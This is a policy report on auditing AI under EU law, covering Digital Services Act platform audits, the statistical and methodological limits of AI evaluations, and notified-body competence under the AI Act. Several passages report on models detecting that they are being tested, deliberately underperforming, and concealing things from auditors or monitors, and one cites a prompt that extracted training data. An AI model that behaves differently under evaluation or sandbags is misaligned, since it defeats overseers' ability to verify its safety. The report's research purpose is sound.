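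Google's implementation report for the second round of audits (Google, 2025) responds to recommendations on recommender transparency and risk assessment, so the auditor had found something to improve in at least one of the company's services.

### The duties auditors declined to judge

In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including the protection of minors, the assessment and reduction of systemic risks, and researchers' access to data. KPMG gave no conclusion on six of TikTok's duties, many of which were the same. In each case the Commission was already investigating the platform.

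The firms argued that they lacked a sufficient basis for an opinion because the investigations might produce significant evidence they had not seen. Their industry coalition, the European Contact Group, had recommended this approach in a position paper. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

Article 37 allows an auditor to withhold an opinion if it explains why it could not reach one. The dispute is over whether an investigation prevents an auditor from reaching an opinion. Holznagel thinks it does not, and points out that EY reported full cooperation from Facebook. An independent opinion would also be most useful on the duties under investigation.

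The firms have a reasonable case for withholding a positive opinion in these circumstances, because an auditor that promises a high level of assurance should be careful when it knows that a regulator may hold contrary evidence. They have a much weaker case for withholding a negative one. If a company can't produce its risk assessment when the auditor asks for it, the auditor can give a negative opinion without knowing what else the Commission has found.

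FTI took roughly this approach at X. The Commission had opened proceedings in December 2023, partly over systemic risks, but FTI audited X's compliance with those duties anyway and reached negative conclusions on some of them. It found basic gaps in X's analysis of its recommender systems, content moderation and advertising. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but failed to produce it. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this only as a way to reduce risk, without considering that leaving the posts up might also create risk.

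X declined to follow these recommendations, citing the continuing investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, it replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, so the public learned less about X's risk management from the second audit than from the first. Changing auditors is legal, and AliExpress also did so, but a company may choose a new firm partly because it expects a milder report.

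The Commission could settle the dispute by telling auditors whether they may withhold opinions in these cases. It had not formally done so when Albert wrote in December 2025.

### Whose benchmarks?

The Act contains many words that need interpretation, such as "timely", "frequently" and "effective". In the audit of Facebook, Meta did most of the interpreting. Its contract with EY said that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and EY treated defining ambiguous terms as Meta's responsibility. EY's audit criteria were largely the text of the Act, supplemented by what the audit report calls "Management's definition".

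Facebook, for example, must suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. It defines this as seven or more infringements in a year, and at seven it blocks the user for 24 hours in the area concerned. If the auditor accepts that definition, Facebook can comply without suspending someone who posts illegal content six times a year. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Facebook that one of its definitions was inadequate. But he credits the reports with making the definitions public, so regulators and critics can now challenge them.

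The Commission bears some responsibility for this. Its delegated regulation requires auditors to define their criteria "on the basis of" information that includes the company's benchmarks. Holznagel argues that this requirement can cover only the choice of metrics, because an auditor who adopts the company's reading of the law no longer assesses compliance with the law. His argument fits Article 37 well, but the regulation's preamble makes it harder to defend. The preamble calls for a conclusion of "positive with comments" when a company complies according to its own benchmarks and the auditor has remarks about them, so an auditor could think a benchmark too lax and still pass the company.

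FTI's audit of X suggests that auditors can do better under the same rules. FTI applied specific readability tests to decide whether X's terms and conditions were clear and intelligible, and it disclosed the score it expected.

Without common criteria, readers can't easily compare platforms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that TikTok understood the "main parameters" of a recommender as broad categories of signals, while Snap understood them as the primary factors that determine its output. Google and X did not define the term. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how eight platforms let influencers disclose advertising. It found that auditors judged all eight compliant, although the auditors interpreted the duty differently and checked it with varying rigour.

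Auditors were similarly cautious about systemic risks, for which there are hardly any settled benchmarks. A platform must assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. In at least three first-round audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. Albert notes that they did not go as far as naming a feature the company should have assessed, which would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

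### Audit opinions and Commission findings

One way to judge the auditors would be to see whether the Commission later found breaches where they had found compliance. Their refusal to judge duties under investigation makes this comparison difficult. Here are four cases in which both an auditor and EU officials have taken some position:

| Service and subject | Auditor | Commission |
|---|---|---|
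| TikTok: systemic risks and minors | KPMG gave no conclusion in the first round | Preliminary finding on addictive design, February 2026; finding on children's accounts, July 2026 |
| AliExpress: systemic risks | KPMG gave no conclusion in the first round | €550 million fine related to illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products |
| X: systemic risks | FTI found breaches; BDO then gave no conclusion | Still investigating in December 2025 |
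| Pornhub: minors | FTI found non-compliance in two successive rounds | Officials called for site-wide age verification |

The TikTok case is the most relevant to recommenders. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender might breach the Act (Werner, 2026, *EU Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok’s Addictive Design in Breach*). Anyone who opened the app could see these features, and an auditor with access to TikTok's data could have examined their effects more than a year earlier. But KPMG's first report contained no conclusion on the duties to assess and reduce such risks.

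Euronews' *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults* (2026) concerns the privacy of children's accounts, which falls within Article 28, another duty that KPMG had declined to judge. The European Commission (2026) announced a further preliminary finding against TikTok in November. This is not a final decision, and the company can still contest it.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, so the fine neither confirms nor contradicts FTI's conclusions on systemic risk. The Commission did not overturn a positive opinion in any of the four cases, but this is weak evidence that positive opinions are reliable, because auditors had withheld their opinions on several of the duties where a conflict was most likely.

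### AI built into platforms

These weaknesses have mattered more since July 2026, when EU lawmakers gave the audits a role in supervising AI. Recital 32 of the 2026 amendment concerns AI systems that are built into a very large platform or search engine, or that qualify as one themselves. The Commission is responsible for supervising these systems under the AI Act. According to the recital, the "first point of entry" for assessing them is the risk assessment, risk reduction and audit that the Digital Services Act already requires.

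Officials are thus supposed to start with the platform's own reports and its auditor's findings. Officials enforcing the Digital Services Act may ask the AI Office for its opinion while they analyse these documents, and the Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The arrangement should save companies from describing the same risks twice. Recitals explain a law but do not create duties, so this recital does not exempt these systems from the AI Act's requirements.

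The Commission is investigating X over the risk that its chatbot Grok generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent. In its 2026 risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI can make such images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that the assessment mostly discussed images made elsewhere. A critical auditor could challenge that omission. But if X's auditor again withholds conclusions on duties under investigation, officials who start with the audit will find no independent judgement on the main problem.

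On 31 August 2026 the Commission also designated an AI chatbot, ChatGPT, as a very large online search engine in its own right under the Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Under the delegated regulation, the first audit covers a period that starts four months after notification, and the auditor has up to a year from the start of that period to complete the report. Publication can take another three months, so the report may not be public until spring 2028.

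It isn't yet clear how much of ChatGPT the auditor will examine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no web search. An auditor who examined only search could check which sources ChatGPT cites about an election, but might miss a long conversation in which it encourages a teenager to stop eating.

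Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function, because Article 34 covers risks from a service's "related systems". Even if that argument fails, they think the risk assessment should consider how the model's training and design affect the information people receive. OpenAI will first decide the scope when it writes its risk assessment, and its auditor will then have to decide whether to accept that scope.

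## What can an audit establish, and what can it not?

Readers of an audit report on ChatGPT will want to know whether the service is safe, but an auditor can seldom answer a question that broad, however much of the service they examine. They can often support a narrower claim, though. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to demand evidence that fits a company's claim. For example, a company whose model matches humans on a graduate exam has shown that the model can answer exam questions, which is only a small part of what graduates do at work.

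An audit of the station's face-recognition software might support any of four claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Where the inference weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has testing procedures and follows them | Written procedures, records of past releases, interviews with staff | The auditor sees only a sample of records, and staff can follow a poor procedure faithfully |
| The software made false matches at a measured rate in a given test | Results, test photographs, and the version and settings used | The test may be too small or may measure the wrong thing |
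| The software will perform as well at the station | Tests under the station's conditions, and monitoring after installation | Travellers, equipment, staff and the software itself change |
| Using the software at the station is acceptable | All of the above, and a judgement about law, rights and alternatives | People can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the use |

Auditors can most reliably establish whether staff followed procedures, because they can compare written rules with records of what staff did. But they rarely read every record. If a supplier has released 40 versions of its software and skipped the required tests for four, an auditor who picks three releases at random has about a 72 per cent chance of missing all four.

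### What 3,000 tests without a failure show

Suppose testers send 3,000 people who are not on the watchlist past the cameras, and the software makes no false match. It could still make one in the future. If its true false-match rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of no false match in 3,000 independent tests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. Statisticians therefore call 0.1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the false-match rate. After *n* tests without a false match, this bound is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

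A perfect test result is compatible with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, which would mean about 100 false matches a day at a station with 100,000 daily travellers. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

The bound is much weaker for small groups. If 300 of the 3,000 people were over 70, the bound for that group is about 1 per cent. If people over 70 make up a tenth of the station's travellers, they account for 100,000 of every million uses, and a 1 per cent failure rate would produce 1,000 false matches. All the failures that the overall result allows could therefore fall on older travellers. To get a bound of 0.1 per cent for them, an auditor needs 3,000 tests on people over 70 alone.

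These figures also hold only if the tests are independent and represent the software's actual use. If the testers recruited only 300 people and filmed each of them ten times, recordings of the same person would tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 3,000 tests would provide no more information than 300 independent ones, and the upper bound on the overall failure rate would rise to about 1 per cent. If the testers worked only in daylight, their results would not cover travellers who arrive after dark. If a fifth of travellers arrive then and the software fails for 5 per cent of them, those failures alone would bring the overall rate to 1 per cent, ten times the original upper bound.

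The supplier can also mislead an auditor by choosing which results to show. If it runs 3,000 tests on each of 20 versions, all with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one version passes every test is about 64 per cent. An auditor who sees only the best result might think that version was better than the others, so the auditor needs to know about every test the supplier ran.

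Even a careful result applies only to the version tested. If the supplier retrains the software, the 3,000 tests don't establish that the new version behaves similarly, though the supplier may have good technical reasons to expect it to. General-purpose AI systems change particularly often. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer can alter a system's behaviour by changing its instructions, its filters or the tools it may use, even if the model stays the same. They warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* for continuing evaluation with a legal basis, because short tests reveal little about how a system performs in the real world.

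In February 2026 the American standards institute NIST published a report on the statistics of AI evaluation. According to the research lab Future Ethics, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark from its "generalized accuracy" and asks evaluators to choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. For the station software, these assumptions would include how many different people took part and at what times of day.

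### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A large and representative sample does not help if the system passes the test for the wrong reason. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes software that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy because it had learned to recognise chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Most of the images of collapsed lungs showed patients who already had a drain. When researchers removed those images, performance fell by over 20 per cent. A hospital would want the software to find untreated patients, and the original score gave little indication of how well it could do that.

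Eriksson and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise AI benchmarks, and grouped the problems under nine headings. Their conclusions are not the Commission's official position, but they matter for EU audits because, under the AI Act, benchmarks are meant to help show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, and to help identify general-purpose models with systemic risk.

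One common problem is contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions during training. In 2023 outside researchers gave GPT-4 programming problems from a competition website. It regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later. It had probably memorised the earlier answers. An auditor who used only the older problems would have greatly overestimated its ability. In October 2024 other researchers found that developers had reported how much the test data overlapped with the training data for only 9 of 30 models.

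Outsiders also struggle to check published scores. In one analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, only four came with the scripts needed to repeat the results. Scores on some safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one, which critics call "safetywashing".

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks cannot yet be the main source of the assurance that policymakers want. Their review ends in 2024, and developers have since replaced many of the benchmarks it discusses. Secret or regularly renewed questions can reduce contamination, but they would not have exposed the chest-drain problem if the new X-rays had come from the same hospitals. To find it, someone had to look at the images and ask what the software was responding to.

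### Systems that behave differently in a test

An evaluator learns more from a model's success at a dangerous task than from its failure. If a model breaks into a mock computer network, the evaluator knows it has that ability, but if it fails, a more skilled evaluator might still get it to succeed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds, and that they should not be the main way to ensure safety.

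The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, similarly describes its evaluations as "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes this statement and objects that such evaluations reverse the burden of proof, since companies can proceed until an outsider shows that a model is dangerous. The objection applies less to EU law, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to show compliance before sale. But it does apply whenever a company treats an evaluation that found no problems as proof that none exist.

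Test results can also be misleading if a model detects that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in ordinary use. Apollo Research encountered this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Running more tests would not solve it, since even three million would give a precise estimate only of how the model behaves when tested.

Much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, warns that competition may push developers towards models that do not reason in readable text. It also finds that outside evaluators lack the time and access to check rigorously whether models recognise tests. Tlaie and Farrell compare testing a model through queries alone to doing biology without a microscope.

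Apollo Research (2026) expects that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify claims that people can keep control of a model, and that this could undermine the AI Act and the Code of Practice. Apollo stands to benefit from such access because it carries out these evaluations, but its experience supports the point. Even with deeper access, evaluators might not understand what they saw inside a model, since even its developers have limited insight into how it works.

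### Sound parts in an unsafe whole

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) counts failures of integration among the main causes. Boeing had put updated control software into use without adequate review, and pilots had not learned how to counter its errors. An inspector who examined either the software or the pilots alone could have missed how badly they would work together.

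Something similar could happen at the station. Suppose the matching model produces 100 false alerts a day, and the guards recognise 90 of them as false, so they stop 10 travellers by mistake. Then the supplier redesigns the alert screen with smaller photographs, and the guards recognise only 50, so they stop 50 travellers by mistake. An auditor who measured only the model would report no change, because the model is as accurate as before.

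Davis and colleagues wanted to know how often AI audits cover such interactions. In late 2024 they searched six databases and added 77 documents from their own collections, for a total of 4,259. After removing duplicates, they screened the rest and kept 58 that examined how the parts of an AI system work together, or how the system works with its surroundings or with other AI systems. They coded each document for who took part in the audit, what the audit assessed and what it produced.

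| Feature | Share of the 58 documents |
|---|---|
| Proposes an audit method instead of applying one | 65.5% |
| Uses an internal audit approach | Nearly 75% |
| Refers to an established standard or certification | Under 5% |
| Assesses technical performance | 69.0% |
| Assesses justice | 8.6% |
| Assesses lawfulness | 6.9% |

Davis and colleagues report that most of the audits lacked an independent, external auditor, though they do not give an exact number. Nearly three-quarters used an internal approach, so an outsider could have led the audit in at most about 15 of the 58 documents. More than half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. They conclude that this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

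Even in this selection, some authors tested one part of a system and claimed to have audited the whole. One group claimed to audit systems that recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only how accurately the models classified images. A patient's diagnosis also depends on whether the doctor takes a usable photograph and understands the result.

The review covers research literature, most of which proposes methods that nobody has yet used. It probably underrepresents commercial audits and community projects, and its search ended before most of the EU's new rules applied. Its figures therefore can't establish how many paid auditors are independent today, but they show that researchers had done little to work out how to audit a complete AI system when the EU began to rely on audits.

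Brundage and colleagues warn that when a company runs many systems, an auditor may examine its well-controlled public chatbot and miss an internal model with fewer safeguards. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when a developer connects it to tools and lets it work alone for hours. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes many existing evaluation methods as unsuitable for such agents. A test with one question and one answer can't show what an agent will do after 200 steps, some of which depend on what other people or programs did in the meantime.

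### Rights that no metric captures

If the station software made no errors, the police could identify everyone who took a train to a demonstration, and some people might stay at home as a result. Greater accuracy would make this problem worse. An auditor can measure how often the software identifies people correctly, but this does not show whether the police should identify them at all.

An auditor can measure discrimination by comparing groups, but has to choose what to compare. Some American courts use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. *Can AI be Auditable?* recounts that ProPublica, a news organisation, audited the program and reported systemic bias against defendants of colour. The developer disputed the finding. ProPublica had compared how often the program wrongly labelled people high-risk, while the developer compared how often a high-risk label proved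 correct.

Both sides' figures can be correct. Suppose a program assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 500 in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, the program flags 80 per cent of those who will reoffend and 20 per cent of those who won't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 20% | 50% |

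The program treats the two groups equally in one sense, because people who won't reoffend face the same 20 per cent risk of a wrong flag. But a judge who trusts a flag will be wrong far more often in group B. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes, its developer cannot equalise the two error rates and also the reliability of a flag. The auditor can calculate all these figures, but needs a legal or moral argument to decide which matters most.

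Eriksson and colleagues found the same difficulty in benchmarks. People dispute what "bias" and "fairness" mean, and the meanings shift, so there is no stable correct answer to test against. A benchmark that reduces them to a score can create false certainty. One study of four fairness benchmarks for language models found serious weaknesses in how all four defined what they measured. Two concerned stereotypes, but their makers had not specified what counted as a stereotype.

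An auditor can still do useful work on rights without a metric. For the station software, the auditor could check whether the railway company has a legal basis for using it, whether anyone consulted travellers, how long the company keeps the images and whether people stopped by mistake can complain. These checks establish whether the people in charge considered the right questions and kept their promises. Lawmakers, courts and regulators must still decide whether the use is acceptable, and they may reasonably reject a system that passed every test.

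### Why audits are still worth having

Companies face all these limits when they assess themselves, and they also have a commercial reason to interpret doubtful results favourably. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises how leading developers test for dangerous abilities. An auditor who can't prove that a system is safe may still be able to show that a company's argument for its safety is poor.

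Outsiders have exposed false or exaggerated claims by checking them. X's auditor, FTI, asked for a risk assessment that X claimed to have but could not produce. Researchers gave GPT-4 newer programming problems and showed that its earlier results were misleading, without needing to define intelligence or safety.

Audits also force companies to write things down. Facebook's definition of "frequent" infringements became public in this way.

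Some faults become visible only when someone tries something that insiders did not. In 2023, outside researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. It eventually output several megabytes of text from its training data, some of it sensitive. Eriksson and colleagues cite this as a weakness that existing safety tests had missed. OpenAI's staff could have tried the same prompt, but a team that has spent months working on a model's intended uses may not think of it.

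The most comprehensive evidence that outside evaluators find faults comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and other evaluators from March 2023 to August 2026. They classified 211 of the reports' 1,120 distinct findings about leading models as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard.

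Of 179 findings that met the criteria for significant risk, 154 (86 per cent) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, so the figure does not show that they ignored 86 per cent of the warnings, but outsiders can't tell which problems they fixed. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases led to binding action.

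Finding a fault is much easier than making sure somebody repairs it. Under EU rules, a notified body can at least refuse a certificate, but an outside evaluator under the Code of Practice cannot stop a company from releasing its model.

### Stating how much an audit shows

Auditors can report that they found no serious problems after three weeks of queries or after three years of access to a company's records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such cases in audits of companies that develop the most capable AI models. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and more on what they have checked themselves.

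| Level | Typical time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: Moderate | Months; some access to model internals, internal records and interviews with staff | Sloppy practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment |
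| 3: High | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

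A level 1 auditor might report that, in three weeks of querying a system, they found no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyber-attack. A level 2 auditor might report that they repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. These statements claim less than "the system is safe", but a reader can see what evidence supports them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for leading AI developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if companies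 and governments invested soon. The Code of Practice gives 20 business days as an example for outside testing, which would fit level 1.

Some companies now offer more than level 1 requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun to give a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, employee-like access. METR will publish its risk assessments. How much assurance they provide will depend partly on how long the team stays and whether it can investigate matters that Anthropic did not suggest.

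The levels mainly describe how deeply auditors looked and how hard it would be to deceive them. They do not measure the quality of a test, so an auditor with complete access could still use a contaminated benchmark or a sample with too few people over 70. A high level also does not establish that a use is acceptable. An auditor might find with near certainty that a company followed its own safety policy, even if many people consider that policy far too weak.

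A reader therefore needs the details of the tests as well as the level. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to publish enough for others to understand their results and use them responsibly. It is part of a series by an international network of government evaluators that includes the EU's AI Office. Auditors should also state what they left out. Researchers who audited the hiring company Pymetrics examined only one of its products and stressed the importance of "understanding what we were not auditing".

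For the station software, an auditor might usefully report that version 4 made no false matches in tests on 3,000 different people at the alert threshold the station will use, so the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1 per cent. The auditor would add that only 300 of those people were over 70, that all the tests took place in daylight, and that the finding no longer applies if the supplier retrains the software. The railway company would then know to ask for more tests on older people, and some after dark, before it let guards act on the alerts.

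## Who is competent to audit AI?

An auditor who reports that the station software made no false matches in 3,000 tests has to know why the same number of tests on only 300 people would be weaker evidence. The auditor also has to find photographs that appear in both the training and the test data, and judge whether a tired guard could realistically reject a match. Few people can do all of this, so the work needs a team, and somebody has to check that the team is competent. The AI Act sets out who checks notified bodies and how, but there is much less guidance on checking evaluators of general-purpose models.

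### What Article 31 requires

Article 31 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 31* page, sets the requirements for notified bodies. A notified body must have "the requisite competence in the specific field". It must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, of data and data computing, and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It also needs a sound organisation, suitable cybersecurity, and a way to keep up with new standards.

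A sensible team for auditing the station software might include a machine-learning engineer, a statistician, a security specialist and a lawyer who knows discrimination and data protection law. But Article 31 does not specify degrees, years of experience or number of staff, so officials in different countries might disagree about whether a team of three is "sufficient".

A notified body can outsource some of the work. For example, it could pay a university laboratory to measure the false-match rate if the supplier agrees and the laboratory meets the requirements of Article 31. The notified body remains fully responsible for the result and must have enough in-house expertise to evaluate the laboratory's work. A lift certifier with no AI staff therefore can't start certifying AI systems by hiring a laboratory and adopting its conclusions.

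The rest of Article 31 mostly concerns independence, confidentiality and insurance.

### How an organisation becomes a notified body

A German testing company that wanted to assess face-recognition systems would apply to a German notifying authority, a public authority that assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies. The company would describe the procedures and types of AI system for which it claims to be competent, and enclose an accreditation certificate if it has one.

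Each member state has a single national accreditation body, which certifies that assessors meet the standards for their work. Jacobs and colleagues call accreditation the preferred way for a notified body to demonstrate technical competence, but the AI Act does not require it. An assessor without a certificate can give the notifying authority all the documents needed to verify and monitor its compliance with Article 31.

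If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the company is accredited and two months if it isn't, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If anyone objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the designation is justified. If nobody does, the company can start work. The Commission gives it an identification number and adds it to a public list, along with the activities its designation covers. A consultancy can advertise "AI Act audits" without being on this list, so it is worth checking.

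The notifying authority needs expertise too. Article 28 (European Commission, *Article 28*) requires it to have enough competent staff, with knowledge of fields such as information technology, AI and law, including the supervision of fundamental rights. The officials who decide on a designation must not be the ones who assessed the applicant. A member state may have its accreditation body do the assessment and monitoring. An authority without AI specialists will struggle to judge whether an applicant's specialists are competent. To hire them, the authority has to recruit from the same small group of people as the applicants and the AI companies.

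A supplier can choose a notified body in any member state, so one lenient authority could weaken checks throughout the EU. The main protection is the European Commission's power to challenge a designation. According to its *Article 37* page, the Commission can investigate a notified body's competence and ask the member state to take corrective measures. If the member state fails to act, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself.

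Withdrawing a notified body's designation also affects the suppliers it has certified. The authority must have the body suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. Other certificates stay valid for nine months if national officials confirm that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them in writing. That second body must complete its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. If only two or three bodies in the EU can assess face recognition, the others may not have time to take over, so an authority might hesitate to withdraw a designation.

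The procedure does not seem to apply to the market surveillance authorities that assess biometric systems for the police. Article 43 gives them the role of notified body directly, so no outside body has to approve their auditors first.

### Product certifiers and management auditors

How informative accreditation is depends on the standard used, and neither the EU nor the member states have set one for assessments under Annex VII. The European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the network of national accreditation bodies, therefore recommends a standard. Its recommendations are not binding, but they help accreditation bodies in different countries apply the same requirements.

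There are several candidates:

| Standard | Whom it is for |
|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services |
| EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems |
| EN ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies |
| EN ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Bodies that audit and certify AI management systems |

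According to Jacobs and colleagues, EA prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065 because Annex VII is "based on more than just a QMS [quality management system] audit". The notified body also assesses the technical documentation, which EA regards as product certification.

An auditor accredited under EN ISO/IEC 17021-1 has shown that it can judge a company's procedures, but not that it can decide whether a particular product meets its requirements. EN ISO/IEC 17065 is for organisations that make that decision about products.

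ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI work, not how its products perform. A certifier that meets ISO/IEC 42006 should be well prepared for the company audit in Annex VII, but it has not shown that it can examine a training set or design a test.

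ISO/IEC 42006 does not by itself create a legal presumption of competence. Under Article 32, a notified body is presumed competent only if it meets harmonised standards cited in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the parts of Article 31 that those standards cover.

A weakness of EN ISO/IEC 17065 is that it applies to certifiers of every kind of product, so an accreditation body still has to work out what a certifier of face-recognition software should know about face recognition.

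For AI in products, the standard EA prefers depends on the product and the procedure. In most cases, it recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065. Module H, a procedure based on full quality assurance, is an option for some boats and radio equipment, among other products. For module H, EA in several instances prefers EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, on the condition that the auditors know enough to make professional judgements about the product. In three further cases, it prefers the inspection standard, EN ISO/IEC 17020, without any extra condition.

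Similar AI systems could therefore be assessed by a product certifier in one industry and a management auditor in another. EA's extra condition does not solve this, because it concerns knowledge of the product. An auditor may understand a boat's steering well but not know how to test the neural network that controls it.

### What a designation covers

A notified body may assess only the kinds of AI for which its authority has designated it. The kinds are in a list of codes, Annex XIV, which lawmakers added to the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July amendment. There are three groups of codes:

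- AIP codes stand for product laws, with one code for each law in Section A of Annex I.
- AIB codes stand for biometric uses: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition.
- AIH codes stand for technologies, such as machine learning that processes text, or generative AI.

An authority can combine a technology code with a code for a product law or biometric use. The station's auditor would need AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204, for machine learning that processes images and video. Other systems would need other pairs:

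| System | Product law or biometric use | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition at the station | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification | AIH 0204, images and video |
| Software that detects emotions in callers' voices | AIB 0203, emotion recognition | AIH 0202, signals and audio |
| Software that looks for strokes in brain scans | AIP 0111, medical devices | AIH 0204, images and video |
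| Toy car that brakes when its camera sees an obstacle | AIP 0102, toys | AIH 0204, images and video |

The system stops a body from moving into an unfamiliar field unnoticed. A body with the two codes for the brain-scan software could not assess the station software, even though both process images. If the station's supplier began selling its product to detect travellers' emotions, the supplier would need an auditor that also had AIB 0203. A body that wants another code has to repeat the application and notification procedure for the extension.

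The technology codes are broad. AIH 0204 covers everything from a toy's camera to the analysis of brain scans, and AIH 0301 covers all generative AI. A body that has examined 50 systems can also hold the same code as one that has just hired its first engineer. More importantly, Annex XIV does not specify what evidence an authority requires before it grants a code.

Annex XIV gives agentic AI no code of its own and places it under AIH 0401, for "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes". Most current agents run on large language models, so an authority might think that AIH 0301 already covers them, and a cautious body would apply for both. A body could earn AIH 0401 by showing that it understands some other new technology, and could then assess agents without having shown any skill with them. The Commission can add a separate code for agents without a new law, and there is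 a good case for doing so soon, since agents are already in wide use.

There are no codes for hiring, credit, education or the other areas where providers assess their own systems. If the Commission used its power to require notified bodies in those areas, it would presumably have to add codes first, and auditors would have to apply for them. Machinery has no code either, because the amendment moved it out of Section A.

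### Starting before full designation

Hundreds of notified bodies have examined products such as medical devices, lifts and toys for years. However, a designation under medical device law does not authorise them to assess AI in products under the AI Act. Lawmakers addressed this with a transitional rule in Article 43(3).

Under this rule, a body that a member state has already notified under one of the product laws in Section A may assess the AI in those products at once. The condition is that its existing notification included an assessment against four paragraphs of Article 31:

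- paragraph 4, on independence from the provider and its competitors
- paragraph 5, on staying out of the design, sale and use of high-risk AI, and out of consultancy that could create a conflict
- paragraph 10, on integrity and competence in the specific field
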